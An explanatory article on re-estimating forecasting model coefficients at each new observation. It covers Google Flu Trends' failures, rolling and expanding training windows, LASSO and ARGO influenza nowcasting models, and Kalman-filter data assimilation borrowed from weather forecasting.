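# Refitting a forecasting model at every new observation: from weather and finance to epidemic nowcasting

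## The delay in flu reports and the failure of a fixed model

Refitting, also known as dynamic recalibration, means re-estimating a statistical model's coefficients every time a new observation comes in, using the data available by then. Epidemiologists adopted the practice after 2014, mostly in models that estimate the current week's influenza level before health authorities publish a figure. They did so partly in reaction to Google Flu Trends, which Google ran for years at a stretch with the same coefficients and whose estimates were badly wrong in two epidemics.

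### The official figure and why it comes late

The main weekly flu series from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. About 4,000 outpatient providers now report their ILI patients and total patients each week, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. CDC weights the state results by population to calculate the national percentage of patients with ILI. In 2012, during the Flu Trends years, about 1,800 sites reported each week, according to CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*. Because the definition is based on symptoms rather than a laboratory test, other respiratory viruses also raise the percentage.

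A reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday. CDC asks providers for their numbers by the following Tuesday and publishes the figures that Friday. The newest figure is therefore six days old when it appears, and nearly two weeks old just before the next one replaces it. In a fast-growing epidemic, that is a long delay for a hospital deciding how many staff it needs. Some providers report even later, so CDC keeps revising figures it has already published.

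A nowcast estimates the current week's figure before the official one is published. Unlike a forecast, which covers future weeks, it can use data from the week being estimated, such as web searches. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* (Lu, Hattab and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in this sense. *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for the correction of recent figures that have been published but are still incomplete.

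### Fitting a model and judging its estimates

Many nowcasting models are regressions. A regression is a formula that turns something observable now into an estimate of something still unknown, and with a single predictor it is a straight line:

$$\text{ILI}_t = a + b\,x_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ might be the share of all web searches in week $t$ that concern flu, and $e_t$ is the error, the difference between the reported ILI and the line's estimate. To fit the model, a statistician takes past weeks for which both the search share and ILI are known and picks the coefficients $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If $b$ were 5, for example, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the search share would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimated ILI.

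The value of $b$ reflects how much people searched for a given amount of illness during the weeks in the fitting data, and this can change. If people later search twice as much for the same amount of illness, a model with the old $b$ can give an estimate about twice the true level.

Researchers judge such estimates mainly by the root mean squared error (RMSE), where $\hat y_t$ is the estimate, $y_t$ the official figure and $n$ the number of weeks:

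$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat y_t - y_t)^2}$$

The result is a typical error in percentage points of ILI. Because the errors are squared, one miss of four points counts as much as sixteen misses of one point. Many papers also give the correlation $r$, or its square $R^2$, which is close to 1 when two series rise and fall together. But correlation does not measure whether the series are at the same level. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues point out in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (2014) that two series can correlate perfectly and still differ by a constant factor.

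A nowcast's error is also compared with a baseline, usually the naive forecast, which uses the last published value for the current week. The naive forecast takes no work to produce, and a nowcast that is no more accurate adds nothing to what CDC has already published. Outside the steep parts of an epidemic, the naive forecast is hard to beat because ILI often changes little from one week to the next.

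### Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008, and Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, presented the method. The engineers started from the 50 million most common search queries in the US, compared the weekly history of each with the ILI series for 2003 to 2007, and kept the 45 that matched best. They merged these into one variable, the combined share of flu-related searches, and fitted one regression line to it. (They worked with log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, in place of raw percentages, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%.)

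The model had one slope, which Google estimated once. New official figures came out every Friday, but the system did not use them during the season, as Stefansen (2014) later explained on Google's behalf in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*.

The model's first serious test came in late April 2009, when a new H1N1 virus, "swine flu", began to spread in the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the model missed almost all of the spring wave, picking up about 3% of the illness above the normal seasonal level. The official series peaked at 2.7%, while the model's estimates peaked at 1.5%.

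In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), a team from Google and CDC, examined the search queries behind the model. Terms for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the search volume in the original model, and during the pandemic people searched for them less than expected from the official ILI figures. The query "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official series closely. The data therefore still contained some of the right information, but the model had a single slope for all the queries combined, so it could not give more weight to this query and less to the complication terms.

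On 24 September 2009 Google replaced the model by hand with a version that used about 160 terms and added data from the first months of the pandemic to the fit. Searches for flu symptoms rose from 8% of the model's volume to 69%. For August to December 2009, Cook and colleagues report an RMSE of 2.3 points for the old model and 0.7 for the new one. The gain is large, but it is not a clean test of refitting, because Google changed the terms as well as the coefficients and the new model's fitting data included the first six weeks of that period.

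The spring wave also shows that correlation can be a poor measure of a model's accuracy. Olson and colleagues get an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the original model in the months when it missed the epidemic. Cook and colleagues get an $r$ of 0.29 after leaving out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous media attention. Those two weeks probably account for most of the difference.

The revised model did well through the autumn of 2009 and tolerably in the two mild seasons that followed. In January 2013, however, it put the peak of the flu season at 10.6%. The official peak was 6.1% and had come three weeks earlier. Because the peaks fell in different weeks, the gap within a single week was even wider. For the week of 13 January, the model gave 10.56% and CDC gave 4.52%. Santillana and colleagues calculated an RMSE of 2.2 points for the whole season. The $R^2$ for the season was again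 about 0.90.

Google's accounts differ on how often it updated the model in between. Cook and colleagues wrote of annual updates in 2011, and Stefansen wrote in 2014 of retraining once a year. But *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), the company's post-mortem, says that Google had not updated the model annually because the 2009 version had performed quite well. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) supports the post-mortem. It dates the revisions to 2009, August 2013 and August 2014, so the model that failed in 2013 was using coefficients more than three years old.

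The 2013 revision helped somewhat. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014) that the new version still overshot the 2013–14 peak by about 30% and was too high in 23 of 31 weeks. For 2014–15, Google built a model that took in CDC's figures during the season. Kandula and Shaman found that it did not markedly improve on its predecessors, although one season is limited evidence. In August 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop publishing estimates and pass its search data to research groups and CDC instead. It told MobiHealthNews, in *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*, that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data.

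### Why it failed, and how much refitting could have mended

Google blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which Copeland and colleagues argue led worried but healthy people to search for information about flu. The system had filters against sudden spikes in searches, but the engineers had built them for bursts of three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season.

Lazer and colleagues doubt that media coverage explains the error. The model had been running high since well before the coverage. It overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and in the first week of 2012 it was about 65% too high. Few people noticed, because flu was scarce that winter and the absolute error was small. They add that the panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 probably drew at least as much attention, and the 2009 model handled both. But Google had fitted that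 model to data that covered the bird flu scare and the first swine flu wave, which weakens this second argument. The first argument is stronger, because media attention may explain the height of the 2013 peak but not two years of overestimates.

They think the most likely cause is Google's changes to its search engine. The company alters it constantly, and if the results page starts suggesting a flu-remedy query to everyone who types "flu", counts of that query go up with no change in illness. In the data, this looks the same as a change in people's habits, and refitting can adjust for either without identifying the cause. Once the ratio of searches to illness has shifted, each new official figure provides some evidence of the new ratio, which refitting can use to update the coefficients. This adjustment lags by at least the one or two weeks of the reporting delay, and the coefficients reach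 the right values only if the shift lasts. A scare that fades after a month may be over by the time the coefficients have adjusted to it.

In their post-mortem, Google's engineers retrained the same one-variable model on data from 2003 to 2012 and recomputed five weeks of the bad season. They also tried Elastic Net, a form of regression that gives each search term its own coefficient and shrinks the unhelpful ones towards zero.

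| Week beginning | CDC | Live estimate | Same model, retrained | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Dec 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% | 5.26% |
| 30 Dec 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% | 5.15% |
| 6 Jan 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% | 6.20% |
| 13 Jan 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% | 5.82% |
| 20 Jan 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% | 5.39% |

Retraining reduces the average error over the five weeks from 4.6 points to 2.4, which suggests that stale coefficients caused about half of the failure. A yearly refit would not have fixed the other half. Copeland and colleagues likewise write that more data alone do not settle what to do about "truly anomalous years". Elastic Net reduces the average error to 1.1 points. These fractions are rough because they come from only five weeks, which Google chose itself, but the order of the results makes sense.

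Some of the search terms in Google's model were probably bad ones. With 50 million candidates and only a few years of weekly data, many queries will match the flu curve by accident or because they too are popular in winter. Google never published its list, but Santillana and colleagues drew up a comparable one with a public Google tool. The 100 queries that best matched influenza-like illness included "harlem globetrotters", "college basketball standings" and "spring break dates". Cook and colleagues had tried to rule out such matches by holding back one season of data and checking the model against it, and the match was as good as in the other seasons. But all their seasons were ordinary winter ones, so basketball queries would have passed that test too. Because Google's model combined the queries into a single variable, refitting it can only scale them all together, not remove the bad ones.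 When each term has its own coefficient, as in the weekly refitted alternative that Santillana and colleagues proposed in 2014, a refit can push the coefficients of useless terms towards zero, though it still cannot add a query that was not on the list.

The remaining criticism is that Google ignored the flu data it already had, and the table strongly supports this. In the week of 13 January the two latest official figures were 4.33% and 4.65%. Either one, used unchanged as a forecast, would have been within 0.2 points of the truth (the table's figures may differ slightly from those CDC first published), while the live model was off by six points. Lazer and colleagues found the same problem after the 2013 revision. Errors carried over from one week to the next, so anyone who compared last week's estimate with the official figure could have predicted part of this week's error. Over 30 weeks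 of 2013–14 Flu Trends was off by 0.21 points on average, not significantly better than a simple formula based on the official figure from two weeks before. When Lazer and colleagues combined its estimates with recent CDC figures, its own recent errors and the time of year, the average error fell to 0.085. With only 30 national data points, that improvement was not statistically significant, but it was across the ten federal health regions.

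Kandula and Shaman, who think critics judged Flu Trends against goals Google never set for it, reach a similar result by another route. They fed its estimates and the official figures for the preceding three weeks into a correction model, which they refitted for each week. Across the country and its regions, the typical error for 2012–13 dropped from about 2.4 points to 0.8. They did this in hindsight. Because their correction combined past flu data with weekly refitting, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Refitting a model that contains only search terms updates the rate at which it converts searches into estimates of illness, but last week's flu counts directly in this week's estimate only if it is included as a predictor.

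## The refitting procedure, step by step

A refitted model can use the same formula and predictors as a fixed one, but its operators re-estimate its parameters each time a new official figure comes out.

### The weekly loop

In week $t$ a program that refits the model goes through these steps:

1. Collect the official figures published so far and the predictor values for the same weeks.
2. Choose the training window, meaning the stretch of past weeks to use.
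3. Estimate the coefficients from the weeks in the window.
4. Put this week's predictor values into the formula with the new coefficients. The result is the nowcast.
5. Store the nowcast and leave it alone from then on.
6. When the next official figure arrives, go back to step 1.

Step 5 is easy to overlook. Recalculating old weeks with today's coefficients produces estimates that nobody had at the time, and these usually make the model look more accurate than it was. When Santillana and colleagues compared their model with Flu Trends, Google's website showed estimates from the model revised in 2009 even for earlier weeks, so they had to take the original estimates from a graph in Google's paper.

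The notation needs two week numbers, one for the week when the fitting happens ($t$) and one for the past weeks in the training data ($s$). With $K$ predictors, the model in week $t$ is

$$y_s = a_t + \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_{i,t}\,x_{i,s} + e_s \qquad \text{for every week } s \text{ in the window } W_t$$

and the nowcast is

$$\hat y_t = \hat a_t + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \hat b_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$$

The coefficients have the subscript $t$ because each week has its own set. Within one week's fit, though, they are constant, because the program finds the single set that best fits the whole window. Refitting therefore assumes that the relation between searches and illness was roughly stable over the window, even though the model is refitted because that relation changes.

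If official figures arrive $d$ weeks late, the window has to end at week $t-d$. An expanding window contains weeks $1$ to $t-d$ and grows by one week at each refit. A rolling window of length $L$ contains weeks $t-d-L+1$ to $t-d$, so it drops its oldest week whenever it adds a new one. With a two-week delay, a model fitted in week 50 trains on data up to week 48. The search data for week 49 are already available, but they can't be used for training until that week's ILI figure arrives.

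Santillana and colleagues assume a delay of two weeks, while ARGO, the best-known later model, uses one. Either can be right, depending on the day the estimate is made. In *Accurate Influenza Monitoring and Forecasting Using Novel Internet Data Streams*, a study of Boston, the search data for a week are complete by the following Monday, and the city's official figure comes out by that Friday. An estimate made on the Monday for the week that has just ended can therefore use the official figure for the week before it, so $d=1$. An estimate made on a Wednesday for the week still in progress can use official figures only up to two weeks back, so $d=2$.

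The delay matters even more when the model uses past ILI as a predictor. If the newest available figure is two weeks old, the model must also be trained using two-week-old figures as predictors. Otherwise the formula will require a figure that is not yet available.

### A changed search habit, worked through

Suppose that a search index stands at 40 every week and that ILI is 4.0% in weeks 1 to 10. In week 11 ILI falls to 2.4%, but the index stays at 40 because people have begun to search more per case. Official figures are two weeks late, and the model has one slope and no intercept:

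$$\text{ILI}_s = b_t\,x_s + e_s, \qquad \hat b_t = \frac{\sum_{s \in W_t} x_s\,\text{ILI}_s}{\sum_{s \in W_t} x_s^2}$$

Because $x_s$ is always 40, the nowcast is the average ILI in the window, and the least-squares slope is that average divided by 40. The correct slope is 0.10 before the change and 0.06 after it. The table gives each model's overestimate in percentage points.

| Week | True ILI | Fixed model | Rolling window, 4 weeks | Expanding window from week 1 |
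|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| 13 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| 14 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.14 |

Refitting makes no difference for the first two weeks because no official figure from after the change is available yet. In week 13, the figure for week 11 enters the training data. The rolling window then holds three old values and one new one, with an average of 3.6. Each week after that, a new value replaces an old one. In week 16, the window covers weeks 11 to 14 and the error is gone.

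The expanding window never drops the ten old weeks, so its error from week 12 onwards is $16/(t-2)$. The error falls to half the original 1.6 points only in week 22, and to 0.1 in week 162, almost three years after the change. Even with a refit every week, as in the procedure, this model is still more than a point too high after five weeks. The fixed model stays 1.6 points too high for as long as the new habit lasts.

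Short windows look better in this example than they would in practice because the data contain no noise. With a one-week window, the model would be right from week 13 onward. With real data, a slope estimated from one week, or even four, would change with every random fluctuation in the reports, which is why flu models use much longer windows.

It also assumes that the change lasts. Suppose instead that the extra searching is a four-week scare, and that from week 15 ILI is back at 4.0% with the index still at 40. The fixed model is 1.6 points too high for four weeks and then correct again. The four-week rolling window is too high during the scare and then too low for the next five weeks, by 1.2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 points, because its training data still include scare weeks. Over the whole episode, its errors total 10.4 points, against 6.4 for the fixed model.

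### The 2014 model: 100 search terms and a LASSO

In the notation of Santillana and colleagues, their alternative to Flu Trends reads

$$\text{logit}(I(t)) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} a_i(t)\,\text{logit}(Q_i(t)) + e$$

where $I(t)$ is the share of visits for ILI, $Q_i(t)$ is the share of all searches that use term $i$, and logit is the log-odds transformation that Google had also used. The model contains no past ILI values as predictors. Official figures enter it only through the coefficients.

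Santillana and colleagues took the 100 terms from Google Correlate, a public tool, and chose them by how well they matched ILI up to March 2009. They produced estimates from that month to May 2013, so the choice of terms did not use ILI figures from the test period. The training data start in January 2004 and end two weeks before the week being estimated, so the window grows from about 270 weeks at the first estimate to nearly 490 at the last.

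Ordinary least squares copes badly with 100 terms, many of which are near-copies of one another and some of which concern basketball. The LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) deals with this by adding a penalty to the sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{s \in W_t}\Big(y_s - \sum_i b_i x_{i,s}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |b_i|$$

Each coefficient now adds a penalty proportional to its absolute value, so a term keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty it adds. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary least squares, and at a high enough $\lambda$ every coefficient is zero.

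The LASSO's absolute-value penalty, called $L_1$, can remove terms from the model completely. If the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled so that the squares of each add up to one, the LASSO moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and stops at zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and a coefficient of 0.08 becomes exactly 0. A squared penalty, $\eta \sum b_i^2$, called $L_2$, instead divides every coefficient by $1+\eta$. With $\eta = 0.25$, the 0.50 again becomes 0.40, but the 0.08 becomes 0.064, so that term stays in the model with a small weight.

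Because the program solves this problem again each week, search terms can enter and leave the model. Santillana and colleagues plot the coefficients over time. "St louis cardinals spring training" has almost no weight throughout, while "flu in children" always has a positive weight. Terms that express worry, such as "is flu contagious", lose weight over the years, and terms for treatment, such as "expectorant", gain it. The model overestimated the peak of the 2012–13 season, and when the official figure arrived two weeks later, dozens of coefficients changed. "Flu incubation" now lowered the estimate, and "flu symptoms" raised it more than before.

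They present this as a correction within two weeks, where Flu Trends had needed two years and a manual revision, but two weeks is only the time until a bad estimate can begin to affect the coefficients. The estimates may then move very little, since one new week is only 0.2% of the data in an expanding window of about 470 weeks. The coefficients probably jumped so much because squared errors give an extreme week far more influence than an ordinary one, and because the LASSO can switch between near-identical search terms with little effect on the fit. This switching also makes a change in one term's coefficient weak evidence that people have changed how they use that term.

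### ARGO: past flu levels and a two-year window

Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, kept the 100 search terms and the weekly LASSO. They added past ILI as a predictor and replaced the expanding window with a rolling one of 104 weeks. The name stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". An autoregressive term is an earlier value of the series that the model is estimating, and ARGO has 52 of them, one for each of the preceding 52 weeks:

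$$y_s = \mu + \alpha_1 y_{s-1} + \dots + \alpha_{52}\,y_{s-52} + \beta_1 X_{1,s} + \dots + \beta_{100}\,X_{100,s} + e_s$$

Here $y_s$ is the log-odds of ILI in week $s$, and $X_{i,s}$ is the logarithm of that week's search volume for term $i$. A full year of past values lets the model capture seasonal patterns. In practice, the previous week's ILI matters most, and the values from about half a year and a year earlier sometimes help.

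ARGO needs 156 weeks of official figures before it can make its first estimate, because the oldest of its 104 training weeks needs the 52 weeks before it as predictors. Yang and colleagues have data from January 2004, so their earliest estimates date from January 2007.

Yang and colleagues derive the linear formula from a hidden Markov model, in which one process drives another that is easier to observe. In their model, each week's flu level depends on the levels in previous weeks, and searches in a given week depend only on that week's flu level. If the random parts follow normal distributions, the best estimate of current ILI is a weighted sum of past ILI and current searches. The derivation assumes that the link between flu and searches is constant, so it supports the form of the equation but not the weekly refit, which they add because they expect that link to change.

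The model has 153 coefficients (52, 100 and the constant) and only 104 weeks to estimate them from. With more unknowns than observations, countless sets of coefficients reproduce the training data perfectly, and least squares cannot choose among them. A penalty has to do it. In their most general version Yang and colleagues minimize

$$\sum_{s \in W_t}(y_s - \hat y_s)^2 + \sum_{j}\big(\lambda_\alpha|\alpha_j| + \eta_\alpha\alpha_j^2\big) + \sum_{i}\big(\lambda_\beta|\beta_i| + \eta_\beta\beta_i^2\big)$$

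where $\hat y_s$ is the value that the formula gives for training week $s$. The two numbers $\lambda$ set the strength of the $L_1$ penalties and the two numbers $\eta$ that of the $L_2$ penalties, one of each for the autoregressive coefficients $\alpha$ and one of each for the search coefficients $\beta$. Past flu and searches are different kinds of information, so it seems reasonable to give each its own two penalties.

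Four penalty strengths remain to be set. The usual method is cross-validation, which involves hiding part of the training data, fitting the model to the rest with various penalties, and keeping the penalties that best predict the hidden part. With only 104 weeks of data, the hidden parts are so small that the chosen combination depends heavily on chance. Yang and colleagues found the results "highly noisy", so they set both $L_2$ penalties to zero and made the two $L_1$ penalties equal, which left a single $\lambda$ to choose by cross-validation.

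They tested this on the 116 weeks from January 2007 to March 2009, before the period for which they report results. In 99 of those weeks, forcing the two $L_1$ penalties to be equal brought the cross-validation error within one standard deviation of the best attainable. Dropping the $L_2$ penalties met that standard in only 70 weeks, but it made the nowcasts more accurate. Relative to the naive forecast, which repeats last week's value, the RMSE was 0.64 with a single $L_1$ penalty, 0.66 with separate $L_1$ penalties, and 0.67 with a mixture of $L_1$ and $L_2$. With $L_2$ penalties alone it was 1.01 or 1.17, no better than the naive forecast. The more flexible versions include the simple one as a special case but did slightly worse, because they had more to estimate from the same few weeks.

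ARGO keeps an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week. Yang and colleagues report an average of 38 for the 2014 method. They ran that method with a two-year window to make the comparison fair, so their results for it are not those of the original expanding-window design. ARGO probably needs fewer terms because last week's ILI already contains much of the information the searches would add.

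Past ILI gives the model a second way to correct its errors, besides refitting. ARGO's estimate was too low in the first week of the spring 2009 outbreak because the autoregressive terms pulled it towards the usual level for the season. The following week, the refit moved some weight from those terms to the searches, and Yang and colleagues attribute the recovery to this shift. But the new official figure had also entered the formula as last week's ILI, which would have raised the estimate even with the old coefficients. A quick recovery in a model with autoregressive terms therefore does not prove that refitting works.

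The *argo* software still uses this design. One setting switches between a sliding window and all available data, and another sets the reporting delay. The software also returns the coefficients for every past week, so a user can see what changed and when.

### What a refit does not change

Both models re-estimate more than a hundred coefficients each week, yet people decide most of what goes into them. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) distinguishes updating a model's parameters from replacing its form, such as its set of predictors or its seasonal structure. A LASSO refit falls partly between the two because it selects predictors by setting coefficients to zero, but only from a list that someone drew up beforehand.

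That list is the fixed part that matters most. Santillana and colleagues criticize Flu Trends because the language people use in searches changes, with "swine flu" and "H1N1" as examples. Neither term is among their 100, because their selection data end in March 2009, just before the pandemic. ARGO first used a list from March 2009, then a second one from May 2010 onwards. The first included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", but the second consisted mostly of flu terms, because the pandemic had peaked in autumn and broken the coincidental match between influenza and the basketball season. The LASSO had often given such unrelated terms a weight of zero, but only a new selection could add better ones. Yang and colleagues kept the second list until 2015, partly to allow a direct comparison with Flu Trends, and note that future users could update it more often.

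Renewing the search terms has become harder since Google shut down Correlate in December 2019. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, started from the two old lists and added related queries suggested by Google Trends by hand, for a total of 161 terms and topics. Much of the vocabulary in such a model dates from 2010, even though the coefficients may be only a week old.

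The penalty structure also stays the same. ARGO picks the size of $\lambda$ by cross-validation, but refitting can't introduce separate penalties for past flu and searches, or group similar search terms. Ning and colleagues changed the model to add this grouping. They sort the terms into clusters, so that "treat flu" and "how to treat the flu" can end up in the same one, and add a penalty that can remove a whole cluster at once. The rest of the loop, including the 104-week window, is unchanged from 2015.

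Refitting also does not change the form of the model, including the weighted sum, the log-odds scale, the 52 past weeks and the two-year window. If searching rises with illness up to a point and then levels off, a straight line will fit badly at high levels however often the program refits it, because refitting only finds the best straight line for the recent data.

### Practices that resemble refitting

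The terms for refitting are used inconsistently, so it is safer to check what changes in the model when a new figure arrives. The flu literature usually calls the procedure "dynamic recalibration". *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies ARGO to eight Latin American countries, describes a model "dynamically recalibrated every week", meaning that the program re-estimates the coefficients on the latest 104 weeks. Forecasters had used "recalibration" in this sense for some time. Tashman (2000) lists "updating versus recalibration of model coefficients" among the choices in testing a forecast. But "refit" can mean nearly the opposite. According to RDocumentation's *refit.TSLM*, the "refit" command in one forecasting package for the programming language R applies the *old* coefficients to new data unless the user asks for re-estimation.

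Flu Trends fed new inputs to a fixed model. Entering identical predictor values in two different weeks shows whether a model is fixed. A fixed model must give the same answer both times, as in the example above, where an index of 40 always means 4.0%. After a refit, the answer can differ. If the model has autoregressive terms, the identical values must include past ILI, because a fixed autoregressive model takes new official figures as inputs.

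The Hyndsight tutorial *Variations on rolling forecasts* (2014) shows how similar the procedures look in code. It uses ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors. One version applies the original coefficients to a longer series. Another refits the model, keeping its structure but re-estimating the coefficients before each forecast. Changing one line makes the program also choose the structure again each time. All three versions produce a "rolling forecast", so the term alone does not show whether the model was refitted.

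Google revised Flu Trends manually and only occasionally, when its engineers decided that this was necessary. ARGO's refitting differs because a program could replay the model's whole history from a rule written down in advance. To do the same for Flu Trends, the program would also need the dates on which people at Google lost confidence in the old version, and their judgment about which terms to drop.

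An automatic rule can refit a model less often than at every observation. In *SpatialEpiBench* (2026), a comparison of epidemic forecasting methods, models train from scratch on a rolling window of the latest 100 observations, but only at every eighth time step, and keep their coefficients in between. The "online refitting" in *TERN* (2026), a neural network for epidemic forecasting, takes a single gradient step at every observation, adjusting the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This step does not bring the weights to the best fit for the data, so they depend on their previous values as well as on the training data.

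Some models keep a running estimate of a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the number of people now infected, and correct it with each new observation. This is called updating the state. The coefficients, which describe how the quantity develops, can stay the same. Comparing the stored coefficients before and after an observation arrives shows whether they were re-estimated too. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) updates its estimate of the current level of mortality with each new month of death data, but re-estimates the parameters only after a further full year of data is in. The stated reason is to use new information promptly without making the parameters volatile. The distinction is less clear when a modeler treats the coefficients themselves as the state, because updating the state then changes them too.

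**Probability recalibration** corrects systematic errors in the probabilities that forecasters give to different outcomes. It has little in common with dynamic recalibration except the name. If outcomes to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, apply the correction to 27 influenza forecasters. For each past forecast, they record how much probability it gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are reliable, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the numbers bunch at the ends, the forecasts were too narrow, and the method shifts probability towards the tails of the next forecast.

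An outsider can recalibrate a model's probabilities with only a list of past forecasts and outcomes, but refitting requires the model itself and its training data. Rumack and colleagues recalibrate this way, treating every forecaster as a black box. They corrected each flu season with data from the other eight, including later ones, whereas a refit in week $t$ may use only data available by week $t$.

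## Data assimilation in weather forecasting and what was borrowed from it

Data assimilation estimates the present state of a system by combining a model's forecast with new observations, weighting each by its uncertainty. Weather services have relied on it for decades. In 2012 Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck applied the whole method to a model of how flu spreads. Researchers who refit search-based flu models every week cite it as an inspiration, but their procedure uses different mathematics.

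### The forecast cycle

A weather model uses physical laws to calculate how wind, pressure, temperature and humidity will change at millions of points in the atmosphere. It needs a starting value for every point. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites supply measurements for only some of them, and every measurement has an error. The model's previous forecast fills in the rest, so forecasters work in a cycle, often of 6 or 12 hours:

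1. Run the model forward from the last estimate of the atmosphere.
2. Calculate what the instruments would show if this forecast were right, and compare that with their actual readings.
3. Correct the forecast by some fraction of the difference.
4. Start the next run from the corrected values.

The corrections apply to the state, meaning the current wind, pressure and so on. In the basic version of the cycle, the model's equations stay the same. A weekly refit of a flu regression instead changes the coefficients in the equation.

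### How large the correction should be

The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, calculates the fraction in step 3 from two variances. The variance of an estimate is its expected squared error. For a single quantity, let $x^f$ be the forecast and $P^f$ its variance, and let $y$ be the observation and $R$ its variance. Then

$$K = \frac{P^f}{P^f + R}, \qquad x^a = x^f + K\,(y - x^f), \qquad P^a = (1-K)\,P^f$$

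where $K$ is the gain, $x^a$ the corrected value and $P^a$ its variance.

Suppose a model forecasts an ILI level of 3.0% with variance 0.4, and a measurement gives 4.0% with variance 0.1. The gain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the corrected value is 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 3.8%. Its variance is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, slightly lower than the measurement's 0.1. If the measurement's variance were 1.6 instead, the gain would be 0.2 and the corrected value 3.2%.

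Running the model forward then makes the estimate less certain again. If the model predicts no change and each week adds 0.32 to the variance, the next forecast has a variance of 0.40 and a gain of 0.8, as before. After many weeks, the newest observation gets 80% of the weight, the one before it 16%, the one before that 3.2%, and so on. The program doesn't need to store old observations, because the current estimate and its variance contain everything it needs from them.

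In the doctoral thesis *Modeling the Past, Present, and Future of Influenza*, Farrow (2016) describes the result as optimal in the least-squares sense if the system is linear and all errors are normally distributed. The variances also have to be right. If a forecaster enters a variance of 0.1 for a measurement whose true variance is 1.6, the formula still gives a gain of 0.8 and reports a variance of 0.08. The true variance of the result is 1.04, which is worse than if the forecaster had ignored the measurement.

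### Getting the variances from an ensemble

With many variables, the forecast variance becomes a table of covariances, which measure how errors in one variable relate to errors in another. For a million variables, this table would have a trillion entries. The ensemble Kalman filter avoids building this table by running the model many times from slightly different starting points. It estimates the variances from the spread of the runs and the covariances from how the variables change together across them. According to *Google and the flu* (Henson, 2012), the method came to meteorology in the 1990s and became one of the leading ways to bring large data sets into weather models.

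An ensemble also lets forecasters correct quantities that nobody measures. The table shows three runs of an imaginary flu model. They differ in the reproductive number, $R_0$, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

| Run | Forecast ILI | $R_0$ before | Corrected ILI | $R_0$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.40 | 3.35% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.50 | 3.80% | 1.58 |
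| 3 | 4.0% | 1.60 | 4.25% | 1.62 |

The three forecasts have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 1.0. If the observation is 4.0 with variance 0.25, the gain is 0.8 and the mean moves to 3.8. The variance drops to 0.2, so the runs also move closer together. No one has observed $R_0$, but across the runs each additional point of ILI goes with an additional 0.1 in $R_0$. A rise of 0.8 in mean ILI therefore raises the mean $R_0$ by 0.08. The general rule for an unmeasured quantity $u$ is

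$$\Delta u = \frac{\text{Cov}(u, x)}{\text{Var}(x)}\,\Delta x$$

where the fraction is the slope of a regression line through the runs.

Real ensembles have hundreds of runs, but their spread can still shrink too far after many corrections. The gain then falls towards zero, and new observations hardly affect the estimate. Shaman and Karspeck's flu system counters this by widening the spread slightly before every correction.

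### A flu model corrected like a weather forecast

Shaman, at Columbia University, had studied how dry air helps flu spread. Karspeck was a data assimilation specialist at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and the two had shared an office as graduate students. Karspeck suggested using the assimilation methods of weather forecasting, according to Shaman's account in *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques*, a press release from UCAR, which runs the center.

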